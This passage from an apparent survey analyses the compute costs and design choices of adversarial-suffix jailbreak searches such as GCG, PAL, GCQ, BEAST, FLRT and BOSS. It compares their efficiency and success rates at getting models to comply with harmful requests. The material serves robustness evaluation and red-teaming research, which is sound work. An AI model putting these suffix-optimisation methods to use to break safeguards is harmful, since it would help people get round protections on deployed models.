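The filter adds almost nothing to the chance of finding a useful swap when such swaps are common, but it roughly halves the number of steps needed when they are rare. A random search would have to test about 1,024 candidates per step to match this, so the filter saves compute as long as the gradient takes less compute than 512 measurements.

Gradient estimates can double the share of improving swaps even when they are not very accurate. Suppose again that estimated and actual changes follow a bell-shaped joint distribution, and that one swap in a thousand lowers the loss. If the correlation across the vocabulary is only 0.1, about 2.3 in a thousand swaps on a shortlist of the top 256 tokens out of 32,000 will be improving. A correlation of 0.1 explains only 1% of the variation in the loss, but the shortlist takes only the extreme end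 of the ranking, where a small average advantage makes rare successes much more common. Real distributions may have different extremes, so the figure is illustrative.

Filtering with the gradient may less than double the share of useful swaps, at least on easy targets. Hayase and colleagues' search needed about 40% more queries without gradients, which would be explained by a filter that raised the share of useful swaps by a factor of 1.4. At 512 candidates per step, this is equivalent to about 205 extra measurements, so even this weak filter is worth using if the gradient takes less compute than those measurements.

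## What one search step costs

Nearly all of the compute in a GCG step goes to running the model on hundreds of candidates, so removing the backward pass by dropping the gradient saves little. Ciosek and colleagues write that the backward pass can account for most of the compute needed to generate adversarial examples, but that is true of attacks that compute one gradient and make one change.

### Counting passes through the model

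Researchers usually measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. A model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOPs per token for a forward pass, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass needs about 4N. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) uses both figures to compare attacks. Computing a gradient requires a forward and a backward pass, so it takes about 6N FLOPs per token, as much as three forward passes.

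Even this figure is probably too high. In normal training, half of the backward pass computes derivatives with respect to the weights, which an attacker doesn't need. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* therefore counts 4N FLOPs per token for both passes, the equivalent of two forward passes. Using the gradient to rank the vocabulary adds very little compute. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 4,096-dimensional embeddings, estimating all 640,000 swaps takes about 5 billion FLOPs, less than half a percent of one forward pass over 100 tokens.

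The table uses the higher figure, three passes. It assumes a model with 8 billion parameters and a text of 100 tokens, so one forward pass takes 1.6 × 10¹² FLOPs. The total budget is 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. Ben-Tov and Sharif capped each run at this amount in their comparison of optimizers because one original GCG run uses roughly that much.

| Candidates per step | Gradient's share of the step | Steps with the gradient | Steps without it |
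|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3 of 515 passes (0.6%) | 364 | 366 |
| 128 | 3 of 131 passes (2.3%) | 1,431 | 1,465 |
| 32 | 3 of 35 passes (8.6%) | 5,357 | 5,859 |

At GCG's usual setting, dropping the gradient would buy two extra steps in a run of 364. The number of candidates matters far more. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran GCG with 512 candidates per step and the random search RAL with 32, so on this model GCG would take 364 steps and RAL about 5,860. Yet the two searches would measure almost the same number of suffixes in total, about 186,000 for GCG and 187,000 for RAL. RAL's steps are cheap because they are small, and a gradient-based search with 32 candidates would get nearly as many of them. (Whether many small steps make more progress than a few large ones is a separate question.)

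The same count shows how good a gradient shortlist has to be to pay for itself. Suppose it multiplies the share of useful candidates by r. When useful swaps are rare, measuring B shortlisted candidates is then worth about as much as measuring rB random ones, and the gradient costs three more passes. It pays if rB is greater than B + 3, or

r > 1 + 3/B

To make up for the compute the gradient uses, the shortlist has to raise the share of useful swaps by only 0.6% with 512 candidates per step, but by about 9% with 32. The experiment by Hayase and colleagues suggested that the shortlist raises this share by a factor of around 1.4. At that rate, the gradient saves at least as much compute as it uses in any search that measures eight or more candidates per step.

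The calculation is different for the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues, which tests one change at a time. Computing a new gradient for every candidate would take three-quarters of the compute, and to make up for that, the gradient's shortlist would have to make useful swaps four times as common. But a gradient stays valid until the suffix changes, so a search that rejects most of its candidates could reuse one gradient for many tests, reducing the compute per test.

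Beyer and colleagues' figures for whole attacks also show that a gradient-free step can take a lot of compute. One GCG step takes as much compute as generating 92 replies of 256 tokens each, and one BEAST step as much as 45. BEAST uses no gradient, but with its usual settings it also measures only 225 candidates per step, which is enough to explain the difference. A step of AutoDAN, a gradient-free genetic method, takes as much compute as 322 replies, or three and a half GCG steps. AutoDAN evolves long handwritten prompts, so each measurement probably covers many more tokens.

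The single reply that GCG normally generates at the end of its search takes less than 0.01% of its compute. Beyer and colleagues found that evaluators could match the usual result with as little as a hundredth of the compute by stopping the search early and sampling 100 to 200 replies, although the attack on a request then counts as successful if any one of those replies is harmful.

### What the count leaves out

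FLOPs are useful for comparing attacks because they don't depend on the hardware. They also miss several things that an evaluator pays for.

Computing gradients takes extra memory because the backward pass needs stored results from every layer of the forward pass. A gradient-free search doesn't keep these results. GCG needs them for only one text per step, so they usually take up much less memory than the model's weights. The extra memory matters most when the model barely fits on the GPU.

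Measuring candidates can take a lot of memory too. A language model processes text from left to right, so its internal results for the request don't depend on the suffix that follows. A program can compute them once, store them in a key-value cache, and reuse them for every candidate. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Suffix-Based Jailbreak Evaluation with Prefix-Shared KV Cache*, report that HarmBench requests average 78 tokens and their targets 93. With a 20-token suffix, the request makes up about 41% of the text, and without a cache the model reprocesses the request for every candidate.

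Standard software copies the usual cache for each candidate in a batch. The copies fill the GPU's memory and limit how many candidates it can process together. Wang and colleagues instead keep one copy and expand it temporarily, one layer at a time. Across six attacks and five models, this cut running time by about 40% compared with no cache, almost exactly the request's share of the text. It also halved peak memory compared with the usual cache, and attacks succeeded as often as before.

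Their method still lets the program compute gradients, which general-purpose software for serving language models does not. Gradient-free methods such as BEAST therefore have a practical advantage that FLOP counts don't include, because they can run on serving systems that engineers have already made very fast.

Running time also depends on how fully a program uses the GPU. A GPU can process many candidates in parallel, but a step with only 32 may leave part of it idle, so 5,860 small steps can take longer than 364 large ones that use the same total number of FLOPs. GCG's gradient computation can also leave part of the GPU idle, because it processes a single text and the rest of the step can't proceed until it finishes.

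The quality of the code can matter more than all of this. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared their TROPT implementation of GCG with nanoGCG, a popular standalone one. Both ran on Gemma-3-12B for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, using the same GPU model and the same starting suffixes. Over 45 pairs of runs, they reached similar average losses, 0.60 for TROPT and 0.63 for nanoGCG. But a nanoGCG run took about 149 minutes, roughly 2.5 times as long as the 60 or so for TROPT. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute the difference to many small engineering improvements. For example, nanoGCG repeatedly clears the GPU's memory cache while it adjusts its batches, which is slow. A similar difference in running time between two algorithms from separate codebases is therefore very weak evidence about the algorithms themselves.

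For a searcher attacking a commercial model, the main cost is queries. Providers charge by the token and don't offer gradients, so the searcher pays for every candidate measured on the model. Computation on the searcher's own machine may be cheap by comparison, which favours methods like PAL and GCQ that screen candidates on a local proxy first.

FLOP counts can also miss work done before the attack began. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), whose counting method Ben-Tov and Sharif adopt, counts the FLOPs of every auxiliary model an attack runs, but notes that looking up a ready-made prompt in a table would register as zero FLOPs. The same problem affects AutoDAN and the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues, because both start from prompts that took effort to write or find.

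### Screening candidates with a small model

Since measuring candidates takes nearly all the compute, a search can save far more by measuring fewer of them on the target model than by dropping the gradient. Probe sampling, the method of Zhao and colleagues, does this by having a small draft model screen them first. GCG uses the gradient to propose 512 candidates as usual, and the step then continues as follows:

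1. The draft model measures the loss of all 512. If the draft model is GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, this costs about as much as nine passes through a 7-billion-parameter target.
2. The target model measures 32 of the candidates, chosen at random.
3. The program compares how the two models rank those 32 and computes an agreement score α between 0 and 1.
4. The target model measures the (1 − α) × 64 candidates that the draft model ranks highest. The more the two models agree, the fewer candidates this is.
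5. The search moves to the best candidate that the target model has measured.

With GPT-2 as the draft model, α averages 0.45, so the target model evaluates about 67 candidates per step instead of 512. On Llama-2-7B, this cut the time per step from 9.2 seconds to 2.6, making it 3.5 times as fast, and reduced FLOPs by a factor of five. On Vicuna-7B, the speed-up was 2.1 times. Zhao and colleagues also added simulated annealing, which lets the search accept some changes that raise the loss. The combination was 5.6 times as fast as plain GCG on Llama 2, but GCG with annealing and no draft model was already 3.4 times as fast, so the draft model contributed less than half of the combined speed-up.

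Screening with a different model unexpectedly raised the attack success rate on Llama 2 from 69% to 81%, though the graders only checked for refusal phrases. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the screening adds helpful randomness to a search that is otherwise too greedy. On a separate set of requests, the best setting reached 85%, compared with 66% for plain GCG, but the rate fell to 60% when screening was so strict that the target model evaluated at most eight of the draft model's top-ranked candidates.

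It is not clear how much the draft model knows about which candidates are good. The paper gives the agreement score as

α = 1 − 3Σd² / (k(k² − 1))

where k is the number of candidates ranked and d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. By this formula, two unrelated rankings score 0.5 on average, so GPT-2's 0.45 would be no better than chance. The standard rank correlation has a 6 in place of the 3 and gives unrelated rankings a score of 0. If the program used that version, 0.45 would be a moderate level of agreement.

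The results for other draft models don't show whether the screening is much better than random. Flan-T5 had the highest agreement with Llama 2, 0.61, but the lowest success rate, 57%. Sheared-LLaMA, a cut-down version of Llama 2, had the lowest agreement, 0.35, and the highest success rate, 91%. If the screening is close to random, then probe sampling is little more than GCG with 67 candidates per step, and most of the speed-up would not need a second model. Running plain GCG with 67 candidates would be a simple test.

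### Predicting the gradient instead of computing it

Ciosek and colleagues tried to reduce the computation in the other part of the step. In May 2026 they tested their linear gradient predictor, which uses the model's internal state at a middle layer, inside GCG. The rest of GCG stays the same, so a poor prediction affects only which tokens reach the shortlist.

The data for fitting the formula came from running GCG with real gradients on 80 requests for 25 steps each and saving the suffix at every stage. Adding seven copies of each saved suffix, each with one token changed at random, gave 16,640 examples. The method was then tested on other requests, again for 25 steps. The table gives the success rates on 320 HarmBench requests.

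| Model | Real gradient | Predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 17.2% | 19.4% |

The differences are all well within the margins of error, so the prediction does not seem to have worsened GCG's results. It also made GCG 1.5 to 3 times as fast, far more than the FLOP count can explain. Even if the prediction took no compute, removing three passes from a step would make it 1.5 times as fast only if the step measured no more than six candidates. Ciosek and colleagues used their GCG implementation's default, which is very unlikely to be that low. Most of the gain must therefore come from something other than reduced arithmetic, such as avoiding inefficient code around the backward pass. Zhao and colleagues timed the parts of a GCG step separately and found that computing the gradient and sampling candidates was quick. An evaluator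 with well-optimized code may see much less benefit.

The experiment also can't show that the search needed a gradient of either kind, because its only gradient-free baseline was a single random suffix with no search. That suffix succeeded on 5.9% of the requests for Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% for Llama 2. A better test would keep GCG's measurements and replace the predicted shortlist with random tokens.

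Prediction did lower success rates in attacks that change embeddings directly, where no measured loss corrects a bad gradient. The simplest such attack moves the embeddings once in the direction the gradient indicates. With prediction, it produced six times as many successful attacks per second on Qwen3-4B, but its HarmBench success rate fell from 12.6% to 6.8%. On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, the rate for Qwen2.5-3B fell from 22% to 4%.

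The formula works only for the model, layer, objective and kind of request it was fitted on, so evaluators have to count the time spent fitting it. For one embedding attack, fitting took between 159 and 260 seconds, and the method saved time overall only after 1,280 to 2,113 attacks. For GCG, collecting the examples takes 80 runs with real gradients. If each later run takes a third less time, an evaluator needs about 240 of them to recover the time spent on those 80, not counting the time for the regression itself.

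### Measuring robustness by the attacker's compute

Counting compute can also change how evaluators report a model's robustness. An attack success rate after ten attempts doesn't show whether the attack succeeded on the first attempt or the tenth. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead plots the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average FLOPs used per request. It calls this a risk-compute curve and summarises it by the compute at which the attack has succeeded on half of the requests. The compute count includes the target model, any model that helps write the attack, and the grader that checks each reply.

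The experiments covered three attacks on ten models, with up to ten steps per attack. GCG used 128 candidates per step. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request after each refusal. JailBroken puts the request into a randomly chosen handwritten template. The table compares GCG and JailBroken on three sizes of Qwen2.5, using HarmBench requests, and gives compute in teraFLOPs (10¹² FLOPs).

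| Model size (parameters) | GCG: compute to break half | GCG: success after ten steps | Templates: compute to break half | Templates: success after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 99% | 8 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 81% | 13 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 73% | 23 | 94% |

The main result is that the compute needed for an attack grows with model size far more for GCG than for templates. From the smallest model to the largest, it rose by a factor of 20 for GCG and 2.8 for templates. At 7 billion parameters, succeeding on half of the requests took about 17 times as much compute with GCG as with templates, although the success rates after ten steps were only 21 percentage points apart.

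Much of the twentyfold rise occurs because each pass through the largest model takes about 14 times as much compute as a pass through the smallest. The fall in GCG's success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model is harder for GCG to attack. The grader also makes the templates look less sensitive to model size, because it uses the same compute for every target and accounts for a large part of the little compute each template attempt uses.

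Ehghaghi and colleagues describe GCG as a compute-intensive gradient-based attack, but the gradient accounts for little of the compute. They count it as three of the 131 passes in a step and report that counting it as two or four would change the compute per step by only about 1% on large models. On their curves, a random search with 128 candidates per step would appear to use almost as much compute.

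Extra safety training by reinforcement learning made Qwen3-4B harder to break with templates but easier to break with GCG. The compute needed to break half of the requests with templates rose from 21 to 24.5 teraFLOPs. GCG broke 67% of requests within ten steps on the version with extra training, compared with 36% on the ordinary one. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used only natural-language attacks and so didn't prepare the model for strings of arbitrary tokens.

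Each of these GCG runs took ten steps of 128 candidates, or 1,280 measurements, which is half a percent of a full run by Zou and colleagues. The ordinary Qwen3-4B has an infinite GCG score in the results because the attack broke fewer than half of the requests, but that means only that ten steps weren't enough.

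## Mutation operators, candidates per step and population size

Besides the proposal rule, a search depends on the kind of edit that produces a candidate (the mutation operator), the number of candidates measured per step, and the number of suffixes carried from one step to the next (the population size). These settings can matter more than the gradient. When Hayase and colleagues concentrated each step on one promising position, their search needed about half as many queries, and dropping the gradient afterwards raised the query count by only about 40%. Evidence about any single setting is thin because most papers change several at once.

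### Kinds of edit

GCG's only mutation operator swaps a single token. This suits a gradient-based search because the gradient gives a linear estimate of how each such swap would change the loss. But it also means that replacing every token in a 20-token suffix takes at least 20 steps.

Sitawarin and colleagues tried replacing several random tokens in each GCG candidate, because larger changes might make the search converge faster. However, helpful swaps rarely occur together by chance. If one swap in 200 lowers the loss, only about one random pair in 40,000 contains two helpful swaps. Most pairs with a helpful swap also contain an unhelpful one, which may cancel the gain.

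*Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) describes I-GCG, which combines only swaps that it has already measured. Suppose the suffix is *lamp river kettle*, with a loss of 4.6, and the three best single swaps are *seven* for *lamp* (4.0), *bath* for *kettle* (4.2) and *form* for *river* (4.3). Adding them one at a time gives *seven river kettle*, *seven river bath* and *seven form bath*. If these have losses of 4.0, 3.7 and 4.4, the program moves to *seven river bath*. The third swap lowered the loss by itself but raised it when added to the other two, so the program has to measure the combinations. This adds only a few forward passes to the hundreds that each step already makes.

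GASLITE, an optimizer that Ben-Tov and Sharif developed for attacking search systems, makes seven swaps per step and tests 256 candidates for each. Using one gradient for all 1,792 measurements saves computation, but the later swaps rely on a gradient computed before the earlier swaps.

Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search replaces a block of neighbouring tokens. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's version, the block starts at four tokens and shrinks during the run. Replacing four tokens loses little early on, when most of the suffix is still random, but later a block that long would probably include tokens worth keeping.

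Insertion and deletion can make changes that are awkward to make by replacing tokens one at a time. Suppose the suffix is *fill kettle with water lamp* and a better one is *fill the kettle with water*. Replacement would require changing four of the five tokens, and the loss may rise along the way because the intermediate texts are jumbled. Inserting *the* and deleting *lamp* takes two edits.

The usual gradient doesn't directly estimate the effect of an insertion, because it covers only positions that already exist. A language model's logits can supply candidate tokens for any gap, so insertion is easier to combine with logit-based proposals. FLRT, the method of Thompson and Sklar, inserts tokens this way and has a separate operator that appends a token to the end, as BEAST does. The table gives the probability of each edit under the two schedules they used in most of their experiments.

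| Edit | First schedule, to step 500 | Second schedule, to step 600 | Both schedules, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append a token | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Insert a token | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Delete a token | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Swap a token | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

FLRT measures 16 candidates per step (k₁) and draws each new token from a sample of 64 or 32 tokens (k₂). At the start of a run under the first schedule, about eight of the 16 candidates append a token, and each other type of edit accounts for two or three. Both schedules first build up the text, then mostly revise it. FLRT also limits the text's length. In an attack on ten requests and three models, it stopped inserting tokens once the text exceeded 250 tokens and stopped deleting them once it fell below 200.

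The exact schedule may not matter much. For their main test of single requests, Thompson and Sklar made only insertions for the first 150 steps and then changed the mixture of mutations in stages. They don't recommend this more complicated schedule, because simple schedules, or none at all, seemed to give the same results.

### How many candidates to measure before moving

Zhao and colleagues describe GCG's 512 candidates per step as the setting for optimal performance. Evaluating more candidates makes each step more likely to find an improvement, but it reduces the number of steps the search can take with the same compute.

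Suppose 0.5% of the proposed swaps lower the loss. A step with 32 candidates has a 15% chance of including at least one such swap, and a step with 512 has a 92% chance. Sixteen steps of 32 candidates require the same number of loss evaluations as one step of 512, but on average 2.4 of them include an improvement, compared with 0.92 for the single large step.

This count omits the large step's ability to choose the best of its 512 candidates, which include 2.6 helpful swaps on average. The size of this advantage depends on how much the improvements vary. If they follow an exponential distribution, with small improvements common and large ones rare, the large step gains about 1.5 times the average improvement and the 16 small steps together gain about 2.5 times, so choosing the best swap narrows the gap but doesn't close it. This estimate assumes that helpful swaps stay equally common after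 each move and that a step without an improvement leaves the suffix unchanged.

Small steps lose their advantage when improvements are rare. If only one swap in ten thousand helps, 16 small steps find 0.051 improvements on average and one large step finds 0.050. Small steps are then slightly worse for a gradient-based search, because it has to compute 16 gradients instead of one.

This fits the advice of Thompson and Sklar. A GPU evaluates the most candidates per second when each batch fills its memory, but they often use smaller batches because they found that the loss fell faster with two small steps than with one larger step, especially early in a run.

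Other experiments suggest that 512 candidates are often more than a search needs. Qizhang Li, Yiwen Guo and colleagues gained little by raising GCG's number of candidates from 20 to 512 on Llama-2-7B. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison at equal compute, PAL with 128 candidates did significantly better than GCG with 512. They let PAL use the target model as its own proxy, which made it close to GCG with fewer candidates per step, though PAL samples candidates slightly differently.

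BEAST, by contrast, seems to benefit from more candidates per step. On Vicuna-7B, Sadasivan and colleagues reported success rates ranging from 66% with k = 3 (nine candidates per step) to 98% with k = 15 (225 candidates). But BEAST adds one token per step and stops after 40, so it can't use the compute saved by a smaller k to take more steps. It can search harder only by increasing k. A larger k also widens the beam, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of candidates.

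If a program draws 512 token swaps independently from a shortlist of 5,120, about 25 will be repeats, and measuring them again is wasted work. Sitawarin and colleagues prevent this by never testing the same suffix twice.

### One suffix, a buffer, a beam or a pool

GCG keeps one suffix and never compares it with the new candidates, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. At the 0.5% rate used above, it would rise in about 8% of steps with 512 candidates and 85% with 32. A search that tests few candidates per step therefore needs some way to keep its progress.

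GCQ, the attack by Hayase and colleagues, keeps a buffer of the 128 best suffixes found so far. Suppose the best stored suffix has a loss of 4.0 and the best new candidate has a loss of 4.4. GCG would move to the new candidate. In the published pseudocode for GCQ, the stored suffix stays in the buffer, and the next step tries new swaps on it. A new suffix can replace only the worst one in the buffer, so the lowest loss there never rises.

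Thompson and Sklar's program removes each suffix from the buffer when exploring it. If none of the new candidates is good, the search moves to the next-best stored suffix, which may have a slightly higher loss, so it doesn't have to accept the best of the poor candidates. They report that GCG's occasional increases in loss stopped when they added the buffer.

The buffer also saves queries, which was the main reason Hayase and colleagues introduced it. Each target token can only add to the loss, so once a candidate's running total exceeds the worst loss in the buffer, the program can reject it without measuring the remaining tokens. This reduced the cost of their attack by about 30%.

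They also found that the best and worst losses in the buffer usually differed by at least 3, so the best suffix made the target at least 20 times as likely as the worst. With a gap this large, a search that always explores the best suffix first will seldom reach the worst ones, so much of a 128-place buffer may go unused.

Beam search spreads its effort more evenly because it extends every partial suffix at each step. But if one of BEAST's 15 partial suffixes is much better than the rest, its 15 continuations can fill the next beam, leaving 15 texts that differ only in their last token.

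Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) encourages variety by choosing each of its eight texts with a different fluency weight, though a single text can still fill several of the eight places. When Thompson and colleagues forbade this, the search did substantially worse. The table compares what each method keeps.

| Method | Kept between steps | Candidates per step | Which ones survive |
|---|---|---|---|
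| GCG | 1 suffix | 512 | The best new candidate |
| GCQ | Buffer of 128 | 32 on the target model | The best found so far |
| BEAST | Beam of 15 | 225 | The 15 best continuations |
| Genetic search of Lapid and colleagues | Pool of 10 to 30 | Most of a new pool | The best fifth, plus altered offspring |
| EPO | 8 texts | 256 | The best for each fluency weight |

Of these methods, only the genetic search combines two suffixes. This crossover can bring together useful tokens from both, but it can also separate tokens that worked only as a group.

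Keeping more suffixes is also useful after the search. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) plots the candidates' losses from one GCG run on Llama 2 and shows that many intermediate suffixes jailbroke the model despite having higher losses. Ordinary GCG discards these suffixes.

### Escaping local minima

A suffix is at a local minimum when no single swap improves it, even though a better suffix exists several swaps away. Thompson and colleagues found that GCG and EPO often got stuck at such points. GCG can escape them by accepting a worse suffix, which a strict buffer prevents. Simulated annealing, which sped up GCG in Zhao and colleagues' tests, deliberately accepts worse suffixes for the same purpose.

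A search can also restart when it stalls. Ben-Tov and Sharif's version of random search replaces the whole suffix after 50 steps without progress. At 128 candidates per step, those steps make 6,400 measurements, equal to 1% of the 640,000 possible single swaps. If one swap in ten thousand still helped, there would be 64 possible improvements, and 6,400 random swaps would miss all of them about 53% of the time. The rule can therefore discard a suffix that a single swap could still improve. Changing only a few tokens at random would keep more of the progress, but the search might fall back into the same minimum.

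EPO restarts every 30 steps, whether or not the search has stalled. It picks a fluency weight at random, keeps the text that scores best at that weight and discards the other seven. The results are worse at first because the population has lost its variety, but within about ten steps they are usually substantially better than before the restart across the whole range of fluency.

Even with these restarts, the outcome depended heavily on the starting text. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the same neuron from different random texts, and each run's strongest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. An evaluator who ran it only once could easily have underestimated how strong an activation the search could find.

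### Many short searches or one long one

If the starting point and early luck matter this much, it may be better to divide the compute among several searches. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, tested this by looking for one suffix that works on many requests. Their method, BOSS, divides GCG's usual 500 steps as follows:

1. Run ten separate searches of 30 steps each, with 128 candidates per step.
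2. Choose four of the ten resulting suffixes.
3. Continue each of the four for another 50 steps.
4. Choose one suffix from the original ten and the four continued ones.

They fitted the suffixes to 20 HarmBench requests and tested them on 200. On Llama-2-7B, the attack success rate rose from 43.7% for one long GCG run to 78.7% for BOSS. The average over seven other models rose from 52.5% to 69.7%. (Every prompt also told the model how to begin its reply, so these rates are not comparable with GCG's results on bare requests.)

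Much of the gain comes from how BOSS chooses suffixes. Ranking suffixes by average loss alone can favour one that does very well on easy requests and badly on hard ones, so BOSS first removes suffixes that reach a low loss on too few of the 20 requests. It ranks the rest by a weighted sum of the average loss over all the requests and the average over the worst half.

Xiao and colleagues tested a version that used this rule to choose the four suffixes to continue but chose the final one by average loss. Its success rate on Llama 2 was 55.0%. The full method differs only in the final choice, so that choice accounts for about 24 of the 35 percentage points gained. A fairer comparison would apply the same rule to the intermediate suffixes of a long GCG run.

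They also varied the number of initial searches while keeping the total at 500 steps. Starting several searches generally gave higher average success on the seven other models than starting one. But the gain did not grow steadily with the number of searches, and it often peaked at around ten. With too many searches, each surviving suffix gets few further steps.

BOSS also reduced the search time from 471 minutes to 195. Xiao and colleagues credit the division into stages, but both searches run for 500 steps with 128 candidates per step, so they should need about the same computation. The saving probably comes from the implementation, perhaps from running short searches in parallel.

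A second experiment fitted the suffixes on another model, Yi-1.5-9B, where BOSS raised GCG's success rate from 70.5% to 81.0%. According to the caption, all the standard deviations are placeholders still to be filled in. The error margins are therefore meaningless, and the mistake is a reason to want the whole study independently replicated.

### Where to put the tokens

Most searches place the free tokens after the request. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on 100 harmful requests, placing the tokens either before or after each request, and used GPT-4 as the grader. They then moved each optimised string to the other position and counted a success if either placement worked. The table gives the success rates.

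| Model | Optimised as prefix, tested there | Tested in both places | Optimised as suffix, tested there | Tested in both places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

The better position depends on the model. The prefix did 15 points better on Qwen, and the suffix did 23 points better on Mistral. With 100 requests, the other differences could easily be due to chance. Testing only suffixes would have made Qwen look safer than it is.

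Testing both positions gives the attack a second try, so some increase in success is expected, but the increase was sometimes very large when the string was optimised on a different model. Strings optimised as suffixes on Llama 2 worked on Vicuna for 24% of requests in their original position and for 73% when success in either position counted.

Because the model processes text from left to right, a prefix can change how it processes the request itself, which a suffix can't. Searching for a prefix also takes more compute, because the program can no longer reuse cached results for the request. At HarmBench's average lengths, a search over 20 tokens processes 113 tokens per candidate with a suffix and 191 with a prefix.

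A search can also optimise text on both sides of the request. Thompson and Sklar did this, then removed parts of the finished prompt. On Llama 2, the prompt's success rate on new requests fell from 90% to 43% without the prefix and to 1% without the suffix. Because the search optimised the two parts together, these results don't show how well a search limited to one of them would have done.

*SlotGCG* (2026) spreads the free tokens through the request. It first puts a probing token in every gap, including the two ends, and uses these to weight each gap. It then divides the free tokens among the gaps in proportion to their weights and runs ordinary GCG on them. A ten-token request has 11 gaps, so the usual suffix is one of many possible arrangements.

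### How long the suffix should be

A longer suffix gives the search more ways to influence the reply, which would help explain why Thompson and Sklar's longer prompts reached lower losses. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) proposed that an attacker's control over the output depends on how much of the input the attacker can set. He tested this mainly by changing a model's internal activations directly, and found that the number of output tokens he could dictate grew in proportion to the number of input positions he controlled.

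Swapping real tokens gave much less control. On a model with 70 million parameters, Fort needed about eight input tokens to control each output token. At that ratio, a 20-token suffix would control only two or three output tokens. But on Vicuna-7B, Cherepanova and Zou's 20-token suffixes usually made the model output target texts of up to ten tokens. So the ratio must vary a lot, probably because a model needs less steering to write an ordinary sentence than an arbitrary one.

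Hayase and colleagues found a similar limit when they attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct with 20-token prompts. They succeeded on 97.9% of targets of 20 tokens or fewer, but much less often on longer ones. They then retried 39 failed targets with 40-token prompts and double the budget for each target, and all 39 succeeded, at an average cost of $0.41. Their starting prompts repeated the target as often as space allowed. A 40-token prompt had room for a full copy of every target, so the extra length may have helped mainly by giving the search a better start.

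Longer suffixes take more compute per candidate. If the request, target and 20-token suffix make up 100 tokens, doubling the suffix adds about 20% to the compute for each forward pass. Since ten extra tokens greatly raised Cherepanova and Zou's success rate on Wikipedia sentences, the extra compute may often be worthwhile.

### Candidates that don't survive as text

A search works with token IDs, but a user of a chat product sends text, which the software splits into tokens again, and the new split may be different. In an example from Hayase and colleagues, a search finds the tokens *abc* and *def*, but the tokenizer might always split the combined text *abcdef* into *abcd* and *ef*. The model would then receive tokens that the search never tested, and the measured loss would not apply.

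According to *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), GCG converts each candidate to text and back, and drops it if the tokens have changed. If every candidate fails, GCG keeps them all. This filter needs no forward passes, but it can leave a step with fewer than 512 candidates to evaluate. Sitawarin and colleagues draw replacements until the batch is full again.

Hayase and colleagues keep such candidates but evaluate them as the tokenizer would split them, and they saw no effect on the success rate. Thompson and Sklar avoid the problem by storing the prompt as text throughout, but the program must then track where each token begins and ends.

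They also advise against letting a search use special tokens, such as those that mark the start or end of a text. These tokens can be powerful against some models, but a normal chat interface would remove them or split them into ordinary characters. An evaluator who skips these checks may report a weakness that no user could exploit by typing.

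## Comparisons at equal compute

Most of the experiments described so far compared methods that differed in several ways at once and often had different budgets. In 2026, two groups each ran many published methods on a single task with a fixed limit on FLOPs. Both counted FLOPs in the same way and let each method use them for gradients, a few large steps or many small ones. Their results seem to conflict, since a search that chooses token swaps at random did about as well as GCG in one benchmark, while every gradient-free method did far worse than GCG in the other.

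### Fourteen optimizers on harmful requests

Ben-Tov and Sharif ran 14 optimizers on four open models with between 8 and 26 billion parameters. Each optimizer searched for a 20-token suffix that would make the model likely to begin its reply to a harmful request by agreeing. All the searches used the ordinary token-forcing loss, with no special templates or graders. They ran each optimizer on 15 requests with three random seeds per request on each model, for a total of 180 runs of at most 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs each.

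Losses on easy and hard requests aren't directly comparable, so the researchers ranked the optimizers within each run by the lowest loss they reached, then averaged the ranks. An optimizer that always came first would have a mean rank of 1, and an average one about 7.5. The table shows four of the results.

| Optimizer | Source of the swaps | Candidates per step | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Gradient | 128 | about 3 |
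| MAC | Gradient, averaged over steps | 256 | about 3.5 |
| GCG | Gradient | 512 | about 4.5 |
| RAL | Random | 32 | about 5 |

PAL took its gradients from the target model rather than a proxy. HotFlip, which follows the gradient without measuring any candidate's loss, came last by a significant margin.

In the researchers' statistical test, two mean ranks must differ by at least 1.48 for the difference to be significant. PAL ranked significantly better than both GCG and RAL, which did not differ significantly from each other. However, the test assumes that all 180 runs are independent, even though they come in groups of three that share a model and a request. If each group counted as one task, the threshold would rise to about 2.6, and neither of PAL's leads would be significant.

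The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient. RAL is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient, but it also measures a quarter as many candidates per step, and a sixteenth as many as GCG. Measuring fewer candidates per step is an advantage only when useful swaps are common, so it isn't clear whether this helped or hurt RAL. Running both PAL and RAL with 32, 128 and 512 candidates would separate the effect of the gradient from that of the number of candidates.

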